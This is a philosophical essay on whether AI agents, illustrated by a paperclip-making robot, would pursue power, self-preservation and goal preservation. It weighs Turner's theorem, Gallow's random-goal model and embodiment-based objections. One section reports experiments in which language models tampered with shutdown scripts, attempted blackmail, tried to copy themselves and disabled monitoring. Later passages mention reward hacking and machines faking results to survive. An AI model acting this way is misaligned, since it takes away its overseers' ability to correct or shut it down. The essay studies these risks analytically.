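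A robot with a snapped axle, or with a flat battery in an empty corridor, is much like one that has been switched off, because it can't leave that state. The theorem therefore gives some support to the idea that robots with very different goals would avoid damage. But it applies to agents that follow optimal policies, meaning plans that earn the highest possible reward, in a world with a finite number of states. It doesn't cover a robot that still docks every 4 hours out of habit. It also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, although engineers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

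### Some power or all of it

Thorstad thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence move too quickly from saying that power would help with a wide range of goals to saying that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He uses money as an example. It would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

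Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because it may care at least a little about people in other states.

These examples work because people and states value several things. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no other values to hold it back. It would leave the bank alone only if it thought the robbery would probably leave it with fewer paperclips. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the prediction that future machines will behave like pure maximisers, but not the claim about what a pure maximiser would do.

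Thorstad also gives reasons to expect less extreme machines. He grants that training can produce the wrong goal, as when an agent meant to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he says the known cases are far less extreme than what he is asking about, and that many involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

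His objections to Turner's theorem are stronger. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot can do things like count sheep but from which it can never return. If Dreamland adds ten endings to the three in which the robot stays at work, the best of the thirteen will be in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. By the same reasoning that implied most robots would stay on, most should now enter Dreamland for good. A defender could reply that a clever robot would see that the ten states are much alike and value them similarly, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what the robot would do.

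This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to predict a machine's behaviour by counting its options when its goals are unknown. It doesn't affect the paperclip robot, because no state in Dreamland contains a paperclip.

Thorstad also questions what we can learn about a particular agent by shuffling its rewards. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, a robot that engineers have trained to accept shutdown may not have come close to resisting it. How close it came depends on the training, which the theorem leaves out.

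*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that agents with different goals would seek power, but concludes that the claim may have limited predictive value. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a spare battery would be more useful for some goals, and the key to the storeroom for others. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, a description that fits Bostrom's superintelligence much better than a robot on a factory floor.

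### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by assuming we know nothing about an agent's goals. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. We have no reason to expect Sia to like one outcome more than another, and knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. Gallow proves that in any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would bring more resources or a longer life.

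Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just delay the delivery.

He does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its existing desires in many situations, and to choose acts that lead to more choices later. He illustrates the last with a game that offers a different prize each day. Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, the first has only a one in five chance of being the favourite, so Sia will probably wait.

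This resembles Turner's result, but Gallow shows that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because only roulette leads to further choices. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that two of the biases also have opposite effects on whether Sia chooses a plan for gaining power. One makes Sia more likely to choose such a plan because there are more of them, and the other makes Sia less likely to because they are less predictable. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

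Most of this depends on the assumption that Sia's desires are random. As Cappelen and colleagues note, Gallow's results assume total ignorance about what AI systems want. A paperclip maximiser's desires are not random. It prefers 800 paperclips to 80 in nearly all circumstances, so if we know how much it likes one outcome, we can infer a lot about how much it would like others. Energy and working parts will nearly always help an agent whose goal is to produce a lot of something. Gallow's work is therefore a good reason not to predict that a machine whose goals we don't know would try to survive, but it doesn't affect the battery calculation.

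*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support his more alarming conclusions. An act promotes the paperclip maximiser's goal if it raises the expected number of paperclips, but a robot with vaguer aims has no such measure, so it may be hard to say which of its needs are means to those aims.

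### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

Gallow thinks keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can later choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps its desires, but if it changes them, its new desires will make it choose *a*. Keeping them leaves Sia with two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves it with one. If Sia is equally likely to want each of these three outcomes most, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

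Southan, Ward and Semler reject this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But once the robot has given up the goal of making paperclips, it isn't failing to take the necessary means to any goal it still has.

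A commenter in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that AI systems may well judge the whole future by their current values, roughly as people do. If an engineer offers to reprogram a paperclip-making robot that judges the future this way to make staples, the robot can foresee a week with no paperclips instead of 1,344, and it will refuse.

This reply works for a maximiser, because its utility function covers future paperclips as well as present ones. It works less well for a robot that loses its goal gradually through habit, because the robot never faces such a choice. The robot might not notice the loss, even if it had a good reason to protect its goal.

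### What AI agents have done

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents with narrow tasks form goals that nobody gave them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models had tools, a task and some sign that a person was about to stop or replace them. Some models tampered with the script that would have shut them down. Others tried to blackmail a fictional executive, and one occasionally tried to copy itself.

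The research group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1, the model that tried to copy itself, a strong goal and let it find messages suggesting that it would soon be replaced. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of these tests and to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent. When the researchers removed the strong instructions, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1 per cent of tests.

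The experiments in Chin's review were meant to provoke bad behaviour, and in some the researchers removed less harmful options. Results varied a lot between companies' models, which suggests that training matters as well as having a task to finish. Clear instructions to allow a shutdown usually reduced resistance but did not always end it. The models did not consistently put their task ahead of everything else, so it did not dominate their behaviour.

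It is also uncertain whether the models were pursuing an instrumental goal or following a habit. Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments, suggested that training on mathematics and coding problems may reward models for getting round obstacles. A model trained like this might disable a shutdown script because the script is an obstacle, without working out what staying on would achieve. Palisade also found that models resisted more when they learned they would never run again. This is hard to explain if they were only trying to finish the problems in front of them, since what happened afterwards should have made no difference.

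In December 2025, Palisade tried a similar test with a physical robot. Instructing the robot to allow a shutdown again reduced its resistance but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that having a body does not by itself stop an agent from protecting itself unasked, but it doesn't show whether the robot did so for the sake of its task.

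## The case that a body brings many values with it

If a robot charges its battery only so that it can make more paperclips, then making paperclips must already be its one final goal. The embodiment objection questions whether a robot that moves around in the physical world could have only one final goal. On this view, a body gives an agent many values whether or not anyone assigns it a goal, and the agent couldn't manage without them.

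Critics usually argue for parts of the objection. In full, it goes like this:

1. An agent that acts in the physical world does so through a body, and a body has dispositions that nobody programmed.
2. As the agent acts, it also picks up habits.
3. The environment reacts to what the agent does, and this feedback keeps changing its behaviour.
4. These dispositions, habits and corrections often favour something other than what an assigned goal would favour.
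5. The agent can't set them aside and work out every action from the goal, because it would never finish the calculation.
6. So they often prevail when they conflict with the goal, and the goal doesn't dominate.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The paperclip robot's worn wheel makes it drift left, an earlier job taught it to dock every 4 hours, and a slope in the floor slows it down whatever it is trying to do. Most of the argument depends on the fifth step, because a robot that could work out every action from its goal could notice each conflict and choose paperclips. But the sixth step doesn't necessarily follow, because a robot that can't work out every action might still work out enough to catch the conflicts that would lose it the most paperclips.

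### Where the values come from

Heylighen gives the fullest account of how an agent gets many values. He defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria an agent uses to rate some options above others. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so it must distinguish what helps it from what harms it. He thinks machines have no goals of their own because they don't have to rebuild themselves to survive.

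He takes the idea of a "vicarious selector" from Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge as a product of evolution. A vicarious selector is a mechanism inside an organism that rejects bad actions before natural selection eliminates the organism. For example, an animal's sense of taste stands in for natural selection when it makes the animal spit out a bitter berry that could have poisoned it.

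Selectors of this kind exist throughout the body. A cell's membrane lets food in and keeps toxins out. A bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls. Animals have immune systems, hormones that track their energy reserves, and reflexes that keep them upright. People also have learned associations, beliefs and social norms. The selectors that evolved later tend to guide behaviour further in advance. For example, pain makes an animal pull back after it touches a thorn, while the ability to imagine that pain leads it to avoid the bush.

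According to Heylighen, no part of the organism adds all this up into a single score. Each selector reacts to its own part of the situation, and the selectors often conflict. He compares the way people resolve these conflicts to a discussion between stakeholders. He thinks the conflicts are useful because they stop an organism from taking any one criterion to an extreme.

Vicarious selectors are a slightly odd argument against single goals, since natural selection shaped them all by one criterion, whether they helped organisms survive and reproduce. This doesn't make reproduction an animal's final goal. An animal spits out a berry because it is bitter, and would do so even if the berry were good for it. But a factory owner could build a thousand robots with slightly different reflexes, copy the ones that make the most paperclips, and repeat this for many generations. The resulting robots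 might have separate reflexes for heat, bad wire and low charge, and no component that counts paperclips. Inside the factory, their behaviour would still serve the goal of making paperclips in nearly every conflict. In a new building they might fail badly, as animals do when they eat a sweet but poisonous fruit. Many selectors can therefore produce something very like dominance by a single goal, at least while conditions stay the same.

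Heylighen also argues that nobody could write human values down as a utility function. Someone choosing a product might care about its safety, price, elegance and sustainability, and could easily list 24 such criteria. They would have to score the product on each one and decide whether, say, sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. The criteria might not add up in a simple way, either. This is a good reason to doubt that programmers could give a machine human values by listing them, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could give it a goal like making paperclips, because once they have settled what counts as a paperclip, the machine only has to count how many there are.

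Heylighen's earlier version of the objection concerned intelligence more than values. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he criticised the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion of the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He argued that intelligence could not arise in a closed system, because it depends on a constant, rich exchange with the world through the senses and movement. He thought superhuman intelligence would emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

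Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, replied that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow the growth of machine intelligence. Chalmers answered that the only reason given for expecting this lack was that values need a rich environment, so an AI that had one would not face this limit. These replies are a good defence of very intelligent machines but not of single-minded ones, because a machine with a body and a culture might well acquire the many values that the critics expect.

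### A search that no computer could finish

The support for the fifth step is what Heylighen calls the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. He gives the example of chess, where a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Faster computers hardly help, because a computer that examined every sequence would have to be 30 times as fast to look one move further ahead in the same time.

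A chatbot has even more possible answers to choose from. If it writes 500 words and chooses each from a vocabulary of 10,000, it could produce 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, different answers. An agent acting in the physical world doesn't have a fixed list of moves to choose from.

Animals cope because their values determine what they ignore. Vision, for example, picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly omits the background. Heylighen argues that an agent guided only by a utility function would have no such filter, so it would have to examine everything. Broad instrumental goals would make this worse. A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and sunspots, as well as every human being. It would also have to work out how its remedies affected one another, since replacing wood with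 metal to keep out termites, for example, creates a risk of rust.

This is a broad use of the term "frame problem". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the original problem belonged to logic. Programmers who wanted a machine to reason about its actions had to specify what each action left unchanged, for example that painting an object doesn't move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, they might need nearly 100,000 such statements. Researchers have more or less solved this problem. Philosophers then used the name for the wider question of how a machine could determine which facts are relevant to what it is doing. When a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, it should update its record of where both are, but it can't check every fact it has stored each time it moves.

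Eric Lormand (1998) observed in *Frame Problem* that the term "frame problem" had come to cover objections that were only superficially related. Heylighen conflates the question of relevance with the number of possible sequences. The difference matters because programmers have good ways to handle enormous searches, but philosophers still disagree about relevance.

### Shortcuts that serve one goal

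Chess itself is a problem for the argument. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, although they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They use rules and learned estimates to pick out promising positions. A program may rate positions more highly when its king is safe, but it values a safe king only as a means of winning.

Heylighen discusses such shortcuts himself, but thinks most of them work only for particular kinds of problem. The main general one is hill-climbing, in which an agent keeps moving to whichever nearby option looks best. He points out that this requires valuing each step, not just the final result. But the value of a step can be just an estimate of how much it helps with the final goal.

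The paperclip robot could choose its docking rule this way. It could dock after every 4 hours of work one day and after every 8 hours the next. If it made 160 paperclips on the first day and 192 on the second, it would keep the 8-hour rule because it produced more paperclips, and then follow it without thinking. The robot would need only two trials to choose the rule and wouldn't have to examine every possible day.

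The robot can also ignore most obstacles. Suppose a nesting bird has a one in a thousand chance of ruining a cycle's work of 80 paperclips. The expected loss is 0.08 paperclips, while spending an hour away from the bench to deal with the bird would mean making 10 fewer, so a paperclip maximiser leaves the bird alone. It may never finish listing the things that could go wrong, but it can still make a great many paperclips.

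Heylighen's numbers rule out a perfect maximiser, one that picks the best of all possible actions in a world as complicated as ours. But Yudkowsky's imaginary machine only compares the actions it has examined, and a goal can dominate the behaviour of an agent that pursues it imperfectly.

The question of how a machine decides what is relevant is harder to dismiss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-running debate about it. Some researchers say it is acceptable for a machine with limited computing power to miss some consequences of its actions, since people miss them too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how the machine decides what to leave out. He called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, saw a regress, because a machine can recognise its situation only from the relevant features,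 but which features are relevant depends on the wider situation, which it must also recognise.

These difficulties affect a robot with a dozen values as much as a robot with one, because having more values doesn't help it work out which facts bear on them. A single task can also help determine which facts are relevant. In an example from the encyclopedia, a robot has just taken a cup from a cupboard. If its job is to make tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup. If its job is to clean the cupboard, the relevant fact is that the surface under the cup is now clear.

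Shortcuts do have a drawback, which gives the critics some support. While the robot is following a rule, it isn't checking whether the rule still helps. Suppose it learned to avoid hot surfaces in one factory and then moved to another where they were harmless. It would make fewer paperclips than it could until it tested the rule again, and it might never do so. How often that would happen depends on how the robot learns and checks its rules, and we can't infer that from the size of the search.

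### What a language model would suggest

Heylighen thinks that large language models avoid the frame problem because they don't search. They learn from human writing to predict which words plausibly come next, and they look only a few words ahead. Since people mostly write within ordinary moral limits, the plausible continuations are mostly decent. A model will complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" or "evil", and almost certainly not with "a motor sport".

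He then imagines asking a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. It might suggest machinery, materials and new molecular techniques, perhaps including one that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips. But he claims there is zero probability that it would suggest using human flesh, unless it has read discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment. He thinks that, in general, the model chooses each instrumental goal because it is plausible in context, and not just because it would lead to the final goal.

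Heylighen doesn't test this claim, and human flesh is an easy case for it. A harmful step is more likely to be something ordinary, such as skipping a safety inspection to finish an order, and people have written a great deal about others who did such things. Heylighen himself remarks that history is full of wars, coups and poisonings, and models learn from history books too.

He also admits that a model might take unethical steps to help a well-meaning user. For example, if the user was about to lose their job, the model might look for incriminating information to blackmail their boss. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, by which he means training a model to refuse unethical requests and methods. But if guardrails are needed, plausibility alone is not enough to prevent such behaviour. In some of the experiments that Chin reviewed, models did try to blackmail a fictional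 executive.

A developer could also train a model to maximise one quantity at the expense of everything else. Heylighen expects this to make the model less flexible and creative, and so worse even at its own goal. He also expects it to exploit loopholes in whatever its developers measured, a problem known as reward hacking. These are reasons not to build such a model, but if a machine exploited every loophole in its paperclip count, that count would still dominate its behaviour, even if the machine wasn't very capable.

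A language model has no body, so if it has many values, it got them from text. Heylighen doesn't expect a robotic body to supply values, so on his account such a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to have many of them. A long history of natural selection can supply them, and so can training on what people have written. His argument is therefore more relevant to how engineers produce a robot's mind than to whether they give it a body.

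### Many weak constraints

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore reaches a similar conclusion by considering how minds are designed. The title refers to an imagined AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thinks such stories assume a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. An AI of this design represents the world in explicit statements, draws conclusions from them by logic, and has written goals and a utility function.

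His alternative is a "swarm relaxation intelligence", made of many simple elements, most of which may mean nothing on their own. Each element keeps adjusting its state to satisfy its constraints with the others as well as it can. The constraints are weak, so the system can violate any one of them if enough others conflict with it. Its motivation works the same way, so a decision takes a lot of context into account, and a mistake in one goal statement can't ruin everything.

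In a very simplified version of the paperclip robot, an unfinished order pulls the robot towards the bench with a strength of 3, while a low battery and a hot motor each pull it towards the dock with a strength of 2. If only the battery is low, the robot keeps working. If the motor is hot as well, the pull towards the dock is 4 and the robot leaves the bench, even though neither need alone outweighs the order. A real system would have a huge number of constraints, which would also affect one another.

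But if we raise the strength of the order from 3 to 10, the robot stays at the bench in both cases. The decision works the same way, and one goal now dominates it. Loosemore could fairly answer that a constraint this strong is no longer weak, but he would then need to explain why neither engineers nor training would produce a strong one.

His main evidence is that in 2014 nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, whereas there were already about seven billion people, whom he counted as swarm relaxation intelligences. That is a decent reason to expect general intelligence to come from networks more than from lists of statements. But we can't infer from it how evenly a network's constraints would share control, because humans are only one species with one evolutionary history.

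Loosemore also argues that a logical AI with a disastrous goal would be incoherent. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its information may be out of date and it has to cut its searches short. Yet it would act on its conclusions as if they were certain, even while its programmers objected. He predicts that it would notice this contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation intelligence.

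This confuses doubts about how to achieve a goal with doubts about the goal itself. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips knows that it may have miscounted, so it counts again. Similarly, the programmers' protest would show the AI with the dopamine drips that it had misunderstood them. That would give it a reason to stop if its goal was to do what they meant, but not if its goal was to maximise pleasure as its program defined it. Knowing that it makes mistakes would make such a machine more careful, but would not give it any other goals.

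### From shared bodies to shared morals

In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Joe Cruz argues that an AI with intelligence as general as ours would need a body, and that its values would then vary no more than human values do. He thinks a simulated body would be enough, as long as the AI perceived and thought as if the body were real.

Cruz accepts Bostrom's point that an intelligent agent with quite different values is logically possible. But he thinks real agents face "pre-rational" constraints, which are the conditions of having a body on earth and form the background to any reasoning. A machine could think faster than we do, remember more and make fewer errors, and still be subject to these constraints.

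Cruz accuses Bostrom of assuming "isolated cognition", meaning intelligence that operates only in closed, idealised domains. Early AI researchers worked on chess and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and critics soon doubted that success there would carry over to the real world. Cruz thinks Bostrom makes a related mistake by treating intelligence as a skill that can serve any goal, because this leaves out goals that come from the agent's body or from the objects and culture around it.

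Cruz uses experiments on leeches to show how closely thought and action depend on the body and its surroundings. When researchers studied part of a leech's body in isolation, the nerve cells that drive swimming fired too slowly to produce effective swimming. The leech swam when it had its full body and normal feedback from water. He also cites research on ocean navigation, which depends on the instruments, the crew and their routines together. He admits that some well-known experiments in embodied cognition have failed to replicate, including one in which people gripped a pencil in their mouths.

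The leech example shows that a command from the nervous system may achieve nothing without the right surroundings, but not that the surroundings give the leech another goal. The water helps the leech do what its nervous system was already set up to do, much as a floor with enough grip helps the paperclip robot reach its bench. To show a body competing with a goal, the example would need the leech's body or the water to make the leech do something else.

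The charge of isolated cognition is partly right, because Bostrom's definition leaves out the body. This omission doesn't undermine the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is possible, and Cruz accepts that claim. But predicting which agents will exist requires considering where their goals would come from, and bodies could well be one source.

Cruz proposes three foundations that embodied agents share: resources are limited, agents need one another's help to flourish, and they live among tools and a culture that others have built. Under these conditions, an agent has to take other agents into account. He thinks this leads to questions about fairness, reciprocity and punishment, and so to a morality we would recognise.

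A dock that charges one robot at a time can serve five paperclip robots that each need it for 2 hours in every 10. If the factory buys a sixth, a robot has to wait. A robot that values only its own paperclips then has to take the others into account, but it could do so by taking turns or by jamming their wheels. Cruz lists conflict and deception among the ways to settle such disputes.

The need for cooperation is a better reason to expect decent behaviour, at least from an agent that depends on others. A factory robot needs people to supply its wire and electricity. But Cruz himself says that an intelligence that could satisfy all its desires alone would not need shared values. Bostrom's superintelligence might be in that position, or close to it. Even the factory robot might cooperate only to make more paperclips, in which case it would still have a single final goal.

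Cruz sometimes protects his conclusion through his definition of intelligence. He says that an AI whose goals were too strange would not seem intelligent to us, and he ranks dogs above dolphins and elephants because dogs fit so well into human society. He also sets aside clever special-purpose machines, which he expects people to build for immoral ends. A paperclip maximiser could fail his test of intelligence and still be extremely good at achieving its goal.

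The details of a body may matter more than simply having one. Cruz discusses a theory that traces compassion to the care parents give their young, and points out that AIs need not start out helpless or require parents. If the theory is right, a robot could need energy and space as we do, but lack the history of parental care that gave rise to our compassion.

Even if a body did bring many values with it, they might not be good ones. Many animals are dangerous even though they are not single-minded. Heylighen holds that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces pecking orders and struggles for political power to the same competitive drive. For a similar reason, he warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection could give them values of their own, and they might compete with people for electricity.

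## The view that only a self-maintaining body has goals at all

Heylighen holds that machines have no goals of their own, and some other theorists make this their central claim. If they are right, the goal of making paperclips can't dominate the paperclip robot, because the robot has no goals. The factory owner wants paperclips, and the robot is the owner's tool. This view goes further than the embodiment objection, according to which a robot with a body would have too many values for any one to dominate.

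### How a cell gets a goal

The argument starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a system keeps making its own parts. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023), a philosopher at the University of Vienna, explains the idea with a living cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which depends on the chemical conditions inside the cell. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves, and it consists of fats and proteins that the metabolism made.

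Each of these processes depends on the others. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up a supply of energy, but unlike a cell, it doesn't build the structures that channel that energy. A cell has to keep building them because it falls apart without a constant flow of energy and materials. It is precarious in the sense that it stops existing if its activity stops.

Jaeger thinks goals begin with self-maintenance. To stay alive, a cell must do some things and avoid others, so a bacterium swims towards food and away from poisons. Its first goal is to stay alive, and nobody assigned it that goal. *Naturalizing relevance realization* puts the same standard in the first person, as "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". On this account, a fact is relevant only if it helps or hinders some goal, so nothing can be relevant to a system without goals.

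This is a good explanation of how things can go well or badly for a bacterium. But Jaeger says the bacterium needs no thought or intention to have a goal. If so, a bacterium swimming towards sugar and a robot rolling towards its dock differ mainly in where the tendency came from and in what happens if it fails. Those differences are real, but they don't obviously settle which of the two has a goal.

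The account is also a problem for anyone who cites organisms as proof that bodies prevent single goals. If staying alive is an organism's primary goal, organisms look more single-minded than the embodiment objection implies. Jaeger mentions exceptions, such as animals that sacrifice themselves for their relatives. More usefully, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* that evolution gave creatures a flexible set of more immediate goals that tended to help their ancestors reproduce, and that staying alive is usually central among them. A honeybee that stings and dies is following one of its tendencies over another.

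### Why wheels and a battery don't count

Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. Jaeger points out that a cell has no such division. Its genome codes for the enzymes that read it, and how those enzymes fold depends on the chemistry of the whole cell. Putting a program in a robot doesn't remove the division, because people still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. To be embodied as a cell is, a program would have to make its own hardware for its own purposes. Jaeger thinks this would take a new kind of computer and far more adaptable materials.

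He accepts that a computer can simulate self-production, and that researchers have known this for decades. But he thinks any such simulation would leave out some of what an organism can do, and he notes that current AI systems aren't organised to produce themselves. Adding parameters to a language model doesn't make its parts produce one another.

Beaulieu and Kriegman apply the same standard to robots. They call robots that imitate the look and movement of living bodies "glamour muscles", because people do all the designing, building and maintenance. Their example of a machine with nothing at stake is a phone. Its owner can program it to send increasingly urgent battery warnings, but if the battery runs out, the phone will work just as well once recharged. By their standard, an embodied system has to act to prevent its own disintegration and help determine what its body is and can do. Decay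 alone is not enough, since soufflés and rubber also decay.

Beaulieu and Kriegman describe one machine that came closer. In the 1950s, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask had many small controllers compete to grow metal circuits in a chemical solution. He supplied energy only to those whose circuits showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits became responsive to vibration, although Pask had designed no part to detect it. A robot with light sensors will never turn them into smoke detectors unless its design already allows for that. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that can't move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

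The paperclip robot is closer to the phone than to Pask's circuits. When a worn wheel makes it drift left, its owner may be annoyed, but nothing has gone badly for the robot. On this view, many of the dispositions the embodiment objection relies on are not values at all.

### Whose purpose is it?

In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Inman Harvey (2024) argues that if robots seemed to be taking over, the blame would lie entirely with their human users, since "the robots could not care less." He divides the history of AI into a tradition inspired by computation and one inspired by cybernetics and artificial life. The second made deep learning possible, but he thinks researchers still frame their problems as the first did, as making tools for people to use, and tools have no motivations.

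Harvey may be right about blame, but a machine can be dangerous even when its owner is at fault for what it does. For example, an owner might order a million paperclips and go on holiday, and the machine might strip the wiring out of the building to make them.

Jaeger makes a stronger claim, that an algorithm always acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all. He applies this even to language models, because people gave them the task of completing text. Bostrom's story is a hard case for this claim. Nobody in it wants the earth turned into paperclips, and in Yudkowsky's version nobody even chose paperclips. Jaeger could reply that people supplied the code and the data, but that explains what caused the behaviour, not on whose behalf the machine is acting. He could also say that the behaviour serves nobody's purpose, but then the machine would be very effectively doing something no agent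 wanted, which is what worried Bostrom.

Jaeger has a separate reason for considering it extremely unlikely that a machine with goals contrary to ours would run free in the physical world. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems have no exact definition, whereas an algorithm operates in a small world of code and formatted data, where somebody has defined every problem in advance. Heylighen argued that a pure maximiser would get lost in the frame problem, but Jaeger says an algorithm never encounters that problem because it has only one frame.

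This is a claim about ability, so evidence can count against it. In the experiments that Chin reviewed, some language models tampered with a script that would have shut them down, although nobody had given them the task of avoiding shutdown. Jaeger might call this mimicry of human writing, but the machine would still stay on if the mimicry disabled the script.

### Harm without intelligence

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) agrees that intelligence does not by itself motivate behaviour and that only living things have shown free agency. He concludes that people who fear a superintelligence are worried about the wrong kind of machine. Evolution produced agency in bacteria and insects long before it produced reasoning. Bees can solve counting tasks without a concept of number, by flying past objects in a pattern that simplifies what they see. In 1998, researchers reported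 that a crude robot with a simple neural network had learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, partly because its limited vision and memory made the problem easier. Hossaini thinks a robot like that could spread like an invasive species if it could also produce its own replacements.

He wants engineering standards that stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, and audits of energy use in digital networks to look for unintended agency. He would borrow containment methods from epidemiology. Inspectors could measure compliance with the energy standard, but its scope is odd, because it would prohibit a solar-powered garden light and might permit a self-copying machine that plugged itself into the mains.

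The likelihood of such machines depends on how they are selected for copying. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry expects that AI will not develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people let it evolve by blind natural selection. He compares current development to the domestication of animals, because designers choose which systems to reproduce and favour cooperative ones. He was answering Dan Hendrycks, who believes that competition between developers already exposes AI systems to natural selection. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots that evolve would need only animal-level intelligence to do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

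### A dilemma about bodies

These arguments pose a problem for the embodiment objection. If organisms have many values because they must keep rebuilding themselves, their example doesn't show that an ordinary robot, which doesn't have to rebuild itself, would also have many values.

Some critics of AI expect such a machine to have fewer restraints. According to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an artificial consciousness without human vulnerability and mortality would be indifferent to human values. The paper replies that this difference need not lead to conflict. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026) says that the large AI models now going into robots are still disembodied and are ethically neutral, however much they have learned.

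Engineers could instead try to build a robot that does maintain itself, as some researchers propose. According to *Robots* (2022), robots with needs would look for energy, repair their damaged tissues and invent ways to reproduce. They would have a survival drive, which could conflict with the work people gave them.

Suppose the paperclip robot must spend 20 of every 100 hours rebuilding its own parts and another 20 at the dock, which leaves 60 hours to make 600 paperclips. The factory will close for good in 100 hours, and the robot's parts would last that long without rebuilding. A robot that cared only about paperclips would skip the rebuilding and make 800, while one whose first goal was to keep itself going would carry on rebuilding and make 600. The critics would be right that paperclips did not dominate the second robot's behaviour, but that robot would have its own reason to resist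 the closure.

The dilemma is less severe if embodiment comes in degrees, as Christov-Moore and colleagues think. A partly vulnerable robot might then have several values and only a weak survival drive. *Naturalizing relevance realization* rules this out, because it draws a sharp line between living and non-living things. Staying alive is also a more modest aim than multiplying. A robot that repaired itself but never copied itself might want only a steady supply of electricity and spare parts, and would not spread like Hossaini's invaders.

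Beaulieu and Kriegman see the need to survive as a way to control such machines. An employer doesn't have to specify an employee's every movement, because the employee needs the wages. People could make a machine's survival depend on satisfying them, and reduce its powers whenever its decisions had bad results. This proposal resembles Armstrong's machine that makes paperclips under threat of erasure, and it has a similar weakness. A machine that needs our approval to survive has a reason to earn it, but also to fake good results or find another source of energy.

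The paper on civilised robots aims for something better than control. Its working hypothesis is that a robot with a brain-like design, raised through development and social contact, would tend towards ethical behaviour. If it did, its upbringing would be much of the reason, since many animals maintain their own bodies and have no ethics.

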